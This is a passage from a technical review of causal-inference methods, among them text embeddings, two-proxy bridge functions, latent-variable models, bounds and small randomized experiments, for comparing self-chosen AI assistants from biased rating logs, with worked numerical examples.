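- *As a source of two proxies.* The analyst derives Z from one text and W from another, then solves for a bridge function. The labels may be inaccurate, but their errors must be unrelated.
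- *As a noisy measurement.* The analyst fits a model of how an unseen trait produces the text, the choice and the rating, then adjusts for the inferred trait. This requires the model to recover how the trait relates to all three.

### Adjusting for the text

In *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) ask whether including a theorem improves a paper's chance of acceptance at a conference. Papers on technical subjects need more theorems and may also have different acceptance rates. The data don't list each paper's subject, but the abstract usually indicates it.

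Their method starts from BERT, a language model from 2018, and trains it to predict three things at once: hidden words in the abstract, whether the paper has a theorem, and whether the conference accepts it. The embedding keeps the parts of the text that matter for the comparison and drops much of the rest. The analyst then uses the predictions in a standard estimator such as the direct method.

Veitch and colleagues prove that an embedding is good enough if it keeps what the text reveals about either the expected outcome or the chance of treatment. It can also drop information relevant to only one of the two. But they assume that adjusting for the full text would remove all the confounding.

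Veitch and colleagues tested the method on 11,778 real papers with simulated acceptance decisions, so that they knew the true effect of a theorem on acceptance. The confounder was whether the title used fashionable words such as "deep" or "neural". The table shows the estimates from the direct method.

| | Weak confounding | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
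| No adjustment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Adapted BERT | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Adapted topic model | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The adapted BERT did well when the confounding was medium or strong, but it was slightly worse than no adjustment when the confounding was weak. The topic model, which describes each abstract as a mixture of subjects, was worse than no adjustment when the confounding was strong. BERT without the extra training gave an estimate of −0.25 in a test where the true effect was 0.06. The choice of embedding can therefore matter as much as the decision to adjust, and an analyst can't tell from a real log which embedding is right.

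In another test, Veitch and colleagues made part of the confounding impossible to infer from the text. The estimates got worse as this part grew, but they were always better than the unadjusted estimates. An improvement may still not be enough to rank the better model first. In the strictness example, adjusting for a label that was right 80% of the time improved on the raw averages, but model A still wrongly ranked first. If strictness can be guessed from a user's text with at most 80% accuracy, a better embedding of the same text won't help.

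### Why a richer representation can destroy overlap

Adding more text, such as the user's whole history, may reveal more about the trait, but it also reveals more about the choice of model, including reasons for the choice that are unrelated to ratings.

Suppose the log of 1,000 users also records which brand each person is used to, and this habit affects the choice but not the ratings. When the representation captured only strictness, the chance of choosing A was 0.8 or 0.2, so no weight was larger than 5. With habit included, it might separate 500 users who choose A with probability 0.99 from 500 who choose it with probability 0.01. Only about five people in the second group chose A, and each of their ratings gets a weight of 100 so that together they represent half the population. Estimating A's value as precisely as before would take about 15 times as many ratings.

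Let r be the extra detail in the representation. Among people with the same recorded variables x, P(a | x) is the average of P(a | x, r), so the average of 1 / P(a | x, r) can't be smaller than 1 / P(a | x). Extra detail that predicts only the choice therefore makes the estimate noisier, while detail that also predicts ratings can offset this by reducing the unexplained variation in ratings. If the text names the chosen model, every probability is 0 or 1 and the models can't be compared.

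Training an embedding to predict the choice makes it more likely to keep this kind of detail. Veitch and colleagues require probabilities away from 0 and 1, and in their experiments they excluded documents with a predicted probability above 0.97 or below 0.03. That rule would remove every user in the example above. In milder cases, the estimate would cover only users whose choices are hard to predict, and they may not be typical.

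Their theorem suggests a partial remedy: train the representation to predict only ratings. The representation could then leave out brand habits that don't affect ratings. With limited data, however, it might also leave out a trait that has a small effect on ratings but a large effect on model choice.

### Deriving two proxies from two texts

The two-proxy approach doesn't need text that fully reveals the trait. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, apply it to cases where nobody has recorded the trait for even one person. Their running example compares two kinds of drug for stroke patients. The hidden trait is an irregular heartbeat, which is missing from the structured records but may show up in the clinical notes. The procedure has five steps:

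1. Keep only text written before the treatment. Later notes may describe the outcome, which would link the labels to it directly.
2. Select two texts about each patient, such as nursing notes and a report on a heart scan. Given the trait and the recorded variables, the two texts must be independent.
3. Ask one language model to guess the trait from one text, and a different model to guess it from the other. The guesses are *zero-shot*, which means that the models answer a yes-or-no question without having seen labelled examples. One answer becomes Z and the other W.
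4. Check how strongly the labels are associated, and stop if the association is too weak or too strong.
5. Estimate the effect with the two-stage regression for proxies.

The two labels can't both come from one text, because anything odd about that text can cause errors in both. A lenient user who writes one angry message might get two "strict" labels from it. In the extreme case, Z and W are identical. The bridge equations for model A then give h(1) = 0.600 and h(0) = 0.776, and the estimate is 0.688, the same as the analyst would get by adjusting for a single noisy label.

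The check in step 4 uses an odds ratio, which is the odds that W is "yes" when Z is "yes" divided by the odds that W is "yes" when Z is "no", after adjusting for recorded variables. A value near 1 means that at least one label carries little information about the trait. A very large value suggests that the labels share something besides the trait. Chen and colleagues leave the upper limit to the analyst's judgment and use 2 in their experiments.

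They first tried the procedure on simulated data with a true effect of 1.3, using numbers in place of text:

| Design | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts, one classifier | 1.35 to 1.42 | 1.304 | 1.209 to 1.394 |
| Two texts, two classifiers | 1.82 to 1.94 | 1.343 | 1.273 to 1.425 |
| Same text, one classifier | about 10¹⁶ | 1.430 | 1.405 to 1.495 |
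| Same text, two classifiers | 7.9 to 8.41 | 1.407 | 1.376 to 1.479 |

Both designs with separate texts passed the check, and their intervals contained the true effect. Both designs with a shared text failed the check, and their intervals missed the true effect. One of the classifiers was trained on the true values of the trait, which made the simulation easier in one respect.

The clinical test used real notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and real diagnoses as the hidden trait. Chen and colleagues simulated the treatment and the outcome, again with an effect of 1.3. They ran two open language models, Flan-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, on the notes. Only two of the eight combinations of a diagnosis with two types of note passed the check, both with two classifiers. The estimates for those two had little bias, whereas adjusting directly for one model's label gave large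 biases.

In theory, one classifier is enough if the texts are independent given the trait, but a second one helped with clinical notes. Chen and colleagues knew the true diagnoses, so they could measure how strongly the labels were still associated after accounting for the diagnosis. For valid proxies, the odds ratio should be 1. For heart failure, it was 2.07 when Flan read both types of note and 1.16 when Flan read one type and OLMo the other. They suspect that Flan relied too much on its training and gave similar answers whatever the note contained.

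Separate texts can also share causes other than the trait. One combination of nursing and radiology notes failed the check, and some of the patients turned out to have other conditions, such as lung cancer, that affected both notes. A chat user's fluency in English could similarly affect two samples of their writing.

The upper limit of 2 on the odds ratio would reject many good proxies. In the strictness example, the two valid labels are each right 80% of the time, and their odds ratio is (0.34 × 0.34) / (0.16 × 0.16) = 4.5. When the trait splits the population in half and both labels are equally accurate, a limit of 2 accepts valid labels only if they are right less than about 71% of the time. The combinations that passed included weak labels. OLMo was right about heart failure in 59% of cases, fewer than the 65% it would have gotten right by always answering "no". An analyst who expects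 accurate classifiers therefore needs a higher limit, but this also lets through more labels with shared errors.

### Learning the features of the proxies

A yes-or-no label discards most of a text and can separate only two types of user. A fuller representation could help with traits that have more than two values. *Deep Proxy Causal Learning and its Application to Confounded Bandit Policy Evaluation* (Xu, Kanagawa and Gretton, 2021) learns such representations as part of the estimation. Neural networks turn the action and each proxy into features, which the two-stage regression uses in place of the raw variables. The method then adjusts the networks to reduce the errors of both stages, and repeats.

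The main test simulates airline ticket sales. Price is the action, and hidden demand affects both price and sales. Fuel cost is Z, and the number of visits to the booking page is W. Learned features gave smaller errors than fixed features, both in this test and in another where the action was a 4,096-pixel image.

The method can also evaluate a rule that picks the action from a variable C, such as a router that sends long prompts to model B. The rule's value is the average of h(π(C), W), where π(C) is the action the rule picks. C must be independent of W given the trait, so the estimate can be wrong if people who write long prompts also give unusual app ratings for reasons other than strictness.

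Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that training finds the best possible networks, which their algorithm doesn't guarantee. Better features also can't fix a bad proxy, and if two texts share an error, a flexible network may pick up that error more easily than a yes-or-no question would.

### Inferring the trait with a latent-variable model

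Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, try to reconstruct the trait with a causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE). An encoder estimates a few hidden variables z from a person's proxies, treatment and outcome, and a decoder reconstructs all three from z. Training favors accurate reconstruction and keeps z close to a normal distribution. The usual adjustment formula, with z in place of the trait, then gives the language model's estimated value.

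Louizos and colleagues prove that their autoencoder can estimate the treatment's effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the trait, the proxies, the treatment and the outcome. They don't prove that it will recover this distribution, and they acknowledge that there is little theory on when such an autoencoder finds the true model. They justify the method by arguing that it makes weaker assumptions about the trait than earlier methods, which required knowing, for example, how many values the trait has.

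"Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models" tested CEVAE on records of 11,984 pairs of twins. The "treatment" was being the heavier twin, which lowered first-year mortality from 18.9% to 16.4%. The paper hid one twin from each pair, with the choice depending on the length of the pregnancy, and provided three noisy copies of that length as proxies. CEVAE did slightly worse than ordinary regression when the copies were accurate, but much better when they were noisy. It had a low error even when the copies were pure noise. The 45 other variables in the records may explain this, since some of them, such as a known risk factor for early birth, also carry information about the length of the pregnancy.

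Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested whether CEVAE's estimates converge to the true effect as the sample grows. They did when all the variables were normally distributed and linearly related. When the hidden trait had two values, such as strict and lenient, the estimates converged to a wrong value, although Miao and colleagues' two-proxy formula converged to the right one. In another experiment, two versions of the model fitted the data equally well but only one gave the right effect, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimate is correct.

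Redundant proxies caused a different failure, which matters for text because many words repeat the same information. Rissanen and Marttinen gave CEVAE two valid proxies plus a copy of each. The copies made reproducing the proxies count twice in training, and the model used z to store the proxies instead of the trait. Its estimate then matched the one from adjusting for the proxies directly. In the strictness example, that would bring back the bias of a noisy label.

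Halving the weight on the proxies in training fixed the problem. Reducing it much further made the model ignore the proxies, so the estimate went back to the unadjusted one. With images as proxies, a weight of 0.05 was almost exactly right, but 0.1 and 0.01 were not. With data based on a real study of premature infants, no weight was reliably right. Rissanen and Marttinen could look for the right weight because they knew the true effect, but an analyst with a real log doesn't know it. CEVAE also estimates average effects less well when the treatment groups differ greatly in size, according to *Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder with Uniform Treatment* (2021). This is common for assistants, since a few products have most of the users.

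If an analyst does have a good model of the trait, *Policy Evaluation with Latent Confounders via Optimal Balance* (Bennett and Kallus, 2019) shows how to use it to weight the outcomes. Bennett and Kallus say that no single set of weights can be right for every way the trait might affect outcomes. This is generally true if there are more types of user than values of the proxy, because the weights would then have to satisfy more equations than there are unknowns. It is not true in the strictness example, where the treatment bridge's weights of 6.25 and 0 work whatever the satisfaction rates are.

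Bennett and Kallus therefore choose the weights that minimize the largest error that any relationship between trait and outcome could cause. In simulations, the typical error fell from 0.39 with 200 observations to 0.08 with 2,000. The error of ordinary propensity weighting stayed at about 0.4, and its bias was still 0.418 with up to a million observations. These results assume that the model of the trait is exactly right. The published version also allows an estimated model, but the model's error has to shrink quickly as the data grow. Given what Rissanen and Marttinen found, an autoencoder trained on chat text may not meet that condition.

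### The deconfounder

The *deconfounder*, which Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed in 2019, infers a substitute for the hidden trait from several choices each person makes. For chat users, these might be their assistant, search engine, browser and code editor. The analyst fits a model that explains the choices with a few hidden factors, then adjusts for each user's estimated factors. The idea is that a trait behind several choices makes them correlate, so factors that account for all the correlation should capture the trait.

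A trait that affects only one choice creates no correlation between choices, so the method has to assume that no such trait also affects the outcome. A taste for a certain style of answer could easily break this assumption, because it might affect the choice of assistant and the ratings but not the choice of browser.

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* gave counterexamples in which the same data fit several different effects. It also described a problem with overlap. If a user's factors can be worked out exactly from their choices, users with the same factors may never differ in the choices the analyst wants to compare. The paper recommended proxies or sensitivity analysis instead. Elizabeth Ogburn, Ilya Shpitser and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen later published more counterexamples.

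Wang and Blei replied that those later counterexamples don't satisfy the method's assumptions. Their reply defends the theorem but doesn't make the method much safer to use, because the analyst can't check from the log whether a trait affected only the choice of assistant.

### What this would take for chat users

To apply the two-text design when users choose their own assistants, the analyst would need two samples of each user's writing from before the choice, related only through the hidden trait and the recorded variables. The prompt that led to the rated answer can't provide either proxy, because the analyst has to adjust for it, and a label computed from it is the same for everyone who wrote that prompt.

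Earlier conversations are a better source, but they also contain answers from whichever model the user had at the time. If people stay with an assistant out of habit, a label based on those answers is directly related to the current choice and can't serve as W. Using only the user's own messages reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people react to the answers they get. For example, a user may sound strict in old messages only because the old model was bad.

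If an assistant has memory and consults earlier conversations when it answers, their content can affect the rating directly, so they can't provide Z. They could still provide W if they meet its conditions. Account history such as a paid subscription may affect which model someone chooses, which is acceptable for Z, but it may also bring longer or better answers, which would rule it out as Z.

Text that users wrote outside the chat product would be safer. For example, one language model could judge a user's strictness from old product reviews and another could judge it from forum posts, all written before the user had tried either assistant. Few companies are likely to have both kinds of text for many users. Each model would also need to be asked about a specific trait, and answers about strictness wouldn't correct for expertise or a taste for concise prose.

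User embeddings could replace these labels. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) infer a short vector from a few of a person's past interactions and use it to adapt a language model to that person. Training limits how much the vector can store about those interactions, so that it keeps preferences and drops details such as task content. An analyst could compute one vector from some of a user's interactions and another from the rest, and use them as Z and W.

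Such vectors would have weaknesses as proxies. The same encoder would produce both, so they could share its errors, as Flan's two labels did. Leaving out the content of the task would be a mistake if the hidden trait is task difficulty. If the encoder is trained on the ratings under study, as one from a personalized reward model might be, the vectors will contain part of the outcome they are supposed to help correct.

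Chen, Zhu and colleagues use their vectors for personalization, not to compare models. No published study seems to use text or user embeddings as proxies to compare language models that people chose for themselves. The evidence for these methods comes from simulations and real texts with simulated treatments or outcomes, so it doesn't show whether a chat log contains two valid proxies for strictness, expertise or taste.

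## How do proxy-based corrections fail, and can the failure be detected?

The two-proxy formulas give an estimate even when the proxies don't meet their conditions. In the running example, B is better by 0.10, but A appears better by 0.14 in the raw log. A faulty correction can leave A ahead, exaggerate B's advantage, or produce an estimate that is mostly noise.

### Weak proxies

The bridge divides the difference in ratings between strict and lenient users by 0.6 when the proxy W is right 80% of the time, but by only 0.1 when W is right 55% of the time. This drop in accuracy changes the bridge values for model A from 0.267 and 0.933 to −1.4 and 2.6, and it multiplies the effect of any sampling error in the measured difference by six.

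A weak Z makes the problem worse, because the analyst estimates the bridge by comparing groups with different values of Z. If both labels are 55% accurate, the share of A's users whom W labels strict differs by only 0.006 between the two Z groups. With 1,000 users in the log, the standard error of that difference is about 0.045, so chance can easily reverse its sign. To match the precision of 1,000 ratings when both labels are 80% accurate, an analyst would need about 16,000 ratings if W were 55% accurate and Z still 80%, and about 460,000 if both were 55% accurate.

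With small samples, a valid correction can therefore have a larger error than a biased comparison. Huang and McCartan (2025) make this point about weak proxies in general in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*. In the example with two 55% labels and 1,000 ratings, the corrected estimate's typical error is roughly 1.2, five times the raw comparison's 0.24.

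Proxies with many values bring a related difficulty. The bridge only has to match average ratings within groups, and averaging hides detail, so two very different bridges can fit almost equally well. Mathematicians call such equations *ill-posed*: a tiny change in the data can cause a large change in the solution. The usual repair is *regularization*, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. Ridge regression, for example, picks the coefficients θ that minimize

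‖Σθ − γ‖² + λ‖θ‖²,

where Σ records how the features of Z and W vary together among a model's users, γ records how the features of Z vary with the rating, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty reduces noise but can bring back confounding. Suppose it halves the slope of each bridge in the example with 80% labels, while each bridge still matches its model's overall average. The estimates become 0.66 for A and 0.64 for B, which wrongly ranks A first. With a slope of zero, they return to the raw averages of 0.72 and 0.58.

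Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, measure the strength of a pair of proxies by κ, the smallest singular value of Σ. If the features are the two labels, Σ for model A is the table of joint label shares, and κ falls from 0.050 when the labels are 80% accurate to 0.0016 when they are 55% accurate. The error in each estimated bridge can grow like 1/κ. Wang and colleagues prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimate also grows only like 1/κ, rather than like 1/κ², as multiplying the two error bounds would suggest. Their method therefore allows proxies to weaken as the sample grows, as long as κ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

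They tested this in simulations that estimated the whole distribution of outcomes instead of just the average. With 3,200 observations and the weakest proxies, ridge regularization cut the median error of the outcome bridge from 10.90 to 1.84. It also cut the worst-case bias of the estimated distribution by 96%, but the remaining bias was still about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice B's true lead in the running example.

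Wang and colleagues also constructed 95% confidence bands for the differences between the two distributions' quantiles. These bands contained the true differences in at least 99.8% of runs, compared with 68.4% to 89.2% for a method that also had to estimate a probability density. The proxies in these simulations were weak but valid.

Another repair is to combine many weak measures. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) develops an estimator for one W and many weak Z's. A chat company might have dozens of weak measures of strictness in its account records, but the estimator requires all of them to be valid.

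### Invalid proxies

An accurate proxy can still be invalid. Suppose W comes from the style of a user's prompts, and people who use B pick up a demanding style from it. Both strict and lenient users of B become 10 points more likely to get the label "strict". The correction then treats B's users as stricter than they are and overcompensates, giving 0.567 for A and 0.733 for B, so B's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.167.

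If B made people's prompts sound more relaxed, the error would go the other way, and a shift of 15 points would erase B's lead. Written feedback has the same weakness if users know which model they are rating, because the brand may affect their tone.

An invalid W causes more bias when it is also weak. If W were 55% accurate, a shift of only 2.5 points would erase B's lead, even in an unlimited sample. Huang and McCartan derive a general formula for this bias in linear models, where it also grows with the hidden trait's effect on the outcome.

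Z is invalid if it has its own effect on the rating. Suppose Z records whether someone read a comparison of the models, and readers learn to write better prompts, which raises their satisfaction with either model by 0.05. The true averages rise to 0.625 for A and 0.725 for B, but the correction gives 0.65 and 0.70, which halves B's lead. If the effect were 0.10, the corrected averages would be equal. If the comparison instead raised readers' expectations and lowered their satisfaction, the correction would exaggerate B's lead.

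A variable that fails in one proxy role can sometimes be used in the other. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that a variable that directly affects the outcome may be valid as W but not as Z. It warns that each assignment of roles is a separate causal hypothesis, so an analyst shouldn't keep swapping variables until the answer looks right.

### Allowing for some invalid proxies

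An analyst with several candidates for Z may not have to know which are valid. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) assumes that at least γ of the K candidates are valid, where the analyst chooses γ. The valid candidates don't need to be a majority, but W must be valid.

With two candidates and γ = 1, the method uses only contrasts that average to zero for each value of Z₁ and for each value of Z₂. If Z₂ affects ratings directly, that effect is the same for everyone with the same Z₂, so it cancels out. The same happens if Z₁ is the invalid one. The remaining contrasts contain less information, so a smaller γ requires a stronger form of completeness. The direct effect also has to be the same for both models, which would not be true if a comparison raised expectations of B alone.

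Yu and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 3,000 people, with one valid and one invalid candidate and a true effect of 2.

| Method | Bias | Standard deviation | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proxy known in advance | 0.001 | 0.027 | 96.3% |
| Fortified method, valid proxy unknown | 0.000 | 0.033 | 96.2% |
| Invalid proxy treated as valid | 0.260 | 0.221 | 45.2% |
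| Ordinary doubly robust adjustment | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0% |

Using the wrong proxy was worse than ignoring the hidden trait. The fortified method removed nearly all the bias and was only slightly less precise than a method given the valid proxy. Its bias stayed below 0.01 in three tests where some of its fitted models were wrong.

The estimate should stay the same for every γ up to the true number of valid proxies, so Yu and colleagues suggest trying several values as a check. They did this with eight candidate proxies in hospital data on a heart procedure. The estimated effect on survival over 30 days was −1.25 days with γ = 2, −1.28 with γ = 4, −1.41 with γ = 6 and −1.20 with γ = 8. The estimates are similar, but the check is weak because even the narrowest of their 95% intervals was 1.7 days wide.

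*Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) takes another approach for linear models. Each candidate for Z implies a ratio between how much ratings and W change as the hidden trait changes. Valid candidates imply the same ratio, so the median ratio is correct if most candidates are valid. But invalid candidates can also imply the same ratio as each other. In one of the paper's examples, four candidates imply ratios of 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the data can't show which pair is valid. The paper also extends the method to several candidates for W, some of which may be invalid.

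### More kinds of user than the proxies can separate

Proxies for strictness don't correct for differences in taste, even when they are valid and accurate. Suppose half of the lenient users dislike long answers and model B writes long ones. Each label has an 80% chance of being "lenient" for a lenient user, whether or not that user dislikes long answers.

| | Users | Chose A | Satisfied with A | Chose B | Satisfied with B |
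|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 100 | 40% | 400 | 50% |
| Lenient, don't mind long answers | 250 | 160 | 80% | 90 | 98% |
| Lenient, dislike long answers | 250 | 240 | 80% | 10 | 18% |

The average rating would be 0.60 if everyone used A and 0.54 if everyone used B. But people who dislike long answers rarely choose B, so B's lenient users are 90% satisfied, as in the original example. The log, including its labels, is identical to the original. The bridges therefore give 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B again, wrongly ranking B first by 0.10.

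Completeness fails here because there are three kinds of user and each label has only two values. The check that W and Z correlate among each model's users still passes, since the correlations haven't changed. Fixing this would require proxies with more values that also separate users by taste, such as their earlier ratings of both long and short sample answers.

*Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of failure, in which a confounder affects neither proxy. It also studies an extra trait that affects both proxies but neither the treatment nor the outcome. In a chat log, fluency in English could be such a trait if less fluent writers sound blunt and both labels record that bluntness as strictness.

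Shared errors of this kind make the groups look more different in strictness than they are, so the correction is too small. In the running example, a correlation of 0.25 between the labels' errors gives 0.649 for A and 0.651 for B, which removes almost all of B's lead. If the log records fluency, the analyst can adjust for it. Otherwise, the labels should come from sources that are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

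### Adjustments that make the bias worse

Adjusting for every recorded variable isn't a safe alternative. Suppose a lottery sets each person's default model, which affects the choice but has nothing to do with strictness or ratings. Among strict users, 95% choose B if it is the default and 65% if it isn't. For lenient users, the shares are 35% and 5%. Overall, 80% of strict users and 20% of lenient users choose B, as before, so A still leads by 0.14 in the raw comparison.

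Comparing people with the same default raises A's false lead to 0.164. This is *bias amplification*. Huang and McCartan's formula for ordinary adjustment in a linear model shows why:

bias = β × γ × (remaining variance of the trait) / (remaining variance of the choice),

where β is the trait's effect on ratings, γ is its effect on choice, and "remaining" means after adjustment. Adjusting for the default explains some of the variation in choice, so the denominator shrinks, but it explains none of the trait. Strictness then accounts for a larger share of the variation that is left. The repair is to leave the default out of the adjustment, or to use it as an instrumental variable if its conditions hold.

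Adjusting for a *collider*, a variable that two others both affect, can also create bias, even in a randomized experiment. Suppose a company assigns A and B by coin flip, and everyone rates an answer on the first day. A is slow, and 80% of its strict users cancel within a month, while everyone else stays. If the analyst includes only people who are still customers, 300 of A's 500 users remain, 50 strict and 250 lenient, and their average rating is 0.733. B's users still average 0.70, so A now ranks first.

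Cancellation is the collider here, because the model and strictness both affect it. The fix is to keep everyone in the group they started in and not adjust for anything that happened after they chose a model. Adjusting for text from later conversations can cause the same problem, because both the model and the user's traits affect that text.

### What the data can and cannot test

Chen and colleagues point out in their work on text that the basic two-proxy model implies no testable restrictions. In the example with long answers, two populations produced the same log but the correction was right for only one of them, which shows why a test can't always help. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) also notes that completeness may not be directly testable.

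Proxies with more values make some tests possible. If W has two values, a bridge implies that a group's average rating is a straight-line function of its share of users labelled strict. When Z also has two values, there are only two groups per model, and a line always fits two points. When Z has three values, there are three points per model, and if they don't lie on a line, no bridge based on W fits the data. Even if they do lie on a line, the proxies may still be invalid.

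One valid proxy can be enough to test whether the models differ at all. *Discovering Causal Relationships using Proxy Variables under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes a test that needs W but not Z. If there are two types of user and the choice of model makes no difference to ratings, then plotting each model's average rating against its share of users labelled strict gives a straight line. With three or more models, the analyst can check this. Points off the line show that the models differ, but only if W is valid.

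*Negative-control* checks test for an association that should be absent if the assumptions hold, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains. For example, users could rate a fixed sample answer before they choose a model. Their later choice can't have affected that rating, so after the proxy correction, the sample ratings should not differ between models A and B.

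The check can detect the failure only if the trait that matters affects how users rate the sample. In the example with long answers, suppose users rate a long sample exactly as they would rate B. The correction then gives an average of 0.50 using A's users and 0.70 using B's, a false gap of 0.20 that reveals the problem. If the sample were short and both kinds of lenient user liked it equally, there would be no gap, and the check would pass despite the problem.

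Comparing estimates from several methods can also reveal that an assumption has failed. Huang and McCartan re-analysed data on secret-police surveillance and individual protest in communist Poland. The estimated effect, in standard deviations, was −0.30 with ordinary adjustment, −0.81 with an instrumental variable and −0.63 with proxies. In their model, the three methods should agree if all their assumptions hold, but the first estimate differs from the others by more than chance is likely to explain. The comparison doesn't show which assumptions are wrong. The number of priests who secretly worked with the police served as both the instrument and the treatment-side proxy. If that number affected protest directly, the instrumental-variable and proxy estimates would both be biased.

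A small randomized experiment gives a more direct check, because random assignment doesn't depend on proxies. With 400 people from the same population, a 95% confidence interval for B's lead would extend about 0.09 either side of the estimate. That would usually be enough to reject the raw result, in which A leads by 0.14. It would often miss a smaller failure, such as the estimate from the invalid W, in which B leads by 0.167.

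### Bounds when the proxies are not enough

If the proxies can't determine the model value, they may still narrow its range. Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, derive bounds that don't require completeness and need only one valid proxy. With W alone and no recorded variables, the model value lies between

E[1{A = a} Y] / max P(a | w) and E[1{A = a} Y] / min P(a | w),

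where the maximum and minimum are over the values of W. The bounds also can't go beyond the values that would follow if everyone who didn't use model a had given it the lowest or highest possible rating.

In the running example, 36% of all users chose A and were satisfied. The chance of choosing A is 0.32 for users labelled strict and 0.68 for those labelled lenient. The lower bound on the share of all users who would be satisfied with A is 0.36 / 0.68 = 0.53. Dividing by 0.32 gives more than 1, so the upper bound is instead 0.36 + 0.50 = 0.86, which assumes that the 50% of users who chose B would all have liked A. For B, the bounds are 0.43 and 0.79. Each range contains the true value, but the ranges overlap too much to show which model is better.

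These bounds still assume that a bridge exists and is never negative. The second assumption can fail when W is weak. At 55% accuracy, one of A's bridge values is −1.4, and the formula gives ranges of 0.68 to 0.77 for A and 0.55 to 0.62 for B. These ranges are narrow and don't overlap, but each excludes the true value, and together they rank the wrong model first. The bridge is non-negative for both models only if W is right at least two-thirds of the time. Ghassami and colleagues give wider bounds for bridges that can be negative, but the analyst has to know how low the bridge can go.

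With Z alone, the method takes the average rating in each Z group of a model's users and uses the lowest and highest to bound the average rating everyone else would have given that model. For A, these averages are 0.600 and 0.776, so its model value is estimated to lie between 0.66 and 0.75. This range excludes the true value of 0.60 because 80% of B's users are strict, but neither Z group among A's users is more than half strict, so neither shows how B's users would rate A. The method requires a treatment-side bridge that is never negative, which rules out this situation. Z would have to be about 94% accurate to meet that requirement. Even at 95% accuracy, the ranges would be 0.59 to 0.76 for A and 0.54 to 0.71 for B, which don't settle the ranking.

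Ghassami and colleagues also give bounds that allow W to be directly linked to the choice and Z to the rating, as long as the two proxies are independent given the model and all the confounders. Those bounds require both kinds of non-negative bridge. In the running example, they are 0.62 to 0.86 for A and again miss the true value. If neither kind of bridge exists, none of the bounds described here applies.

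## What do a small randomized experiment and replayed outputs identify?

Assigning models at random removes the confounding without any proxies. But companies tend to keep such experiments small, so the estimates are noisy and may cover only some kinds of prompt. Two larger data sources can help. The observational log contains many more ratings, although they are biased, and replay (rerunning a model on stored prompts) shows what each model would have written.

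### Correcting a large log with a small experiment

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, use a small experiment to learn how wrong a large log is. Let τ(x) be model B's true lead over model A among people with recorded variables x, and let ω(x) be B's lead in the log. If a coin flip assigned the models in the experiment, the method has three steps:

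1. Estimate ω(x) from the log with any standard method.
2. For each person in the experiment, calculate 2Y if they used B and −2Y if they used A. Among people with the same x, these numbers average τ(x).
3. Fit a simple function of x, such as a straight line, to the gap between these numbers and the log's estimate. Add the fitted gap to ω(x) for everyone in the log.

With no recorded variables, this would replace the log's estimate with the experiment's. The log becomes useful when it covers people or prompts that the experiment lacks. Suppose the experiment includes only summaries, where B trails by 0.14 in the log but leads by 0.10 in the experiment. The correction is then 0.24. On code, B trails by 0.04 in the log, and adding the same correction puts B ahead by 0.20.

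That answer is right only if the log's bias is the same for code as for summaries. If employers assign coding assistants without regard to strictness, the log is already correct for code, and A is better for code by 0.04. The experiment contains no ratings of code, so it cannot be used to detect the mistake.

Kallus and colleagues argue that extrapolating the bias is still safer than extrapolating the effect, which may vary in complicated ways. Their assumption is also weaker than the usual assumption of no hidden confounding, which is the special case where the correction is zero for every x. They prove that the corrected estimate converges to the truth if three main conditions hold: the bias has the assumed form, the log covers the kinds of people in the experiment, and, among people with the same x, joining the experiment is unrelated to how they would respond.

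Researchers tested the method on 4,218 first-graders in Tennessee whom a real experiment had assigned to small or regular classes. A random 10% to 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils served as the small experiment. The researchers created a biased log from other pupils by dropping those in small classes who had above-median test scores. Combining the two sources predicted the effects of class size more accurately than either source alone. But they used separate medians for urban and suburban pupils, so the bias was probably similar in both areas, which favours a simple correction.

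Mao and Cui (2026), in *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding*, also use a trial as the anchor, but they don't require its effects to carry over exactly to the target population. They set a limit on the hidden confounding in the observational data and choose the correction with the smallest worst-case error.

### Separating outputs from scores

A rating depends on what the model wrote and how the user judged it. Jin and Syrgkanis propose estimating these two parts from different data. Replay provides the outputs, a small experiment provides the judgments, and a large log is available as a third source.

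The aim is to find q(x, a) = E[Y(a) | X = x], the value of model a for prompt x. The experiment provides a score for each output,

r\*(x, m) = E[Y | X = x, M = m] in the experiment,

which is the average rating that participants give output m in reply to prompt x, whichever model wrote it. The design makes five assumptions:

- *A1, random assignment.* In the experiment, A ⊥ U and A ⊥ U | X. The assigned model is unrelated to the hidden trait, both overall and among people with the same prompt.
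- *A2, faithful replay.* P_replay(m | x, a) = P(M = m | X = x, do(A = a)), where do(A = a) means that everyone has to use model a. The replayed outputs must also be ones that could have occurred in the experiment.
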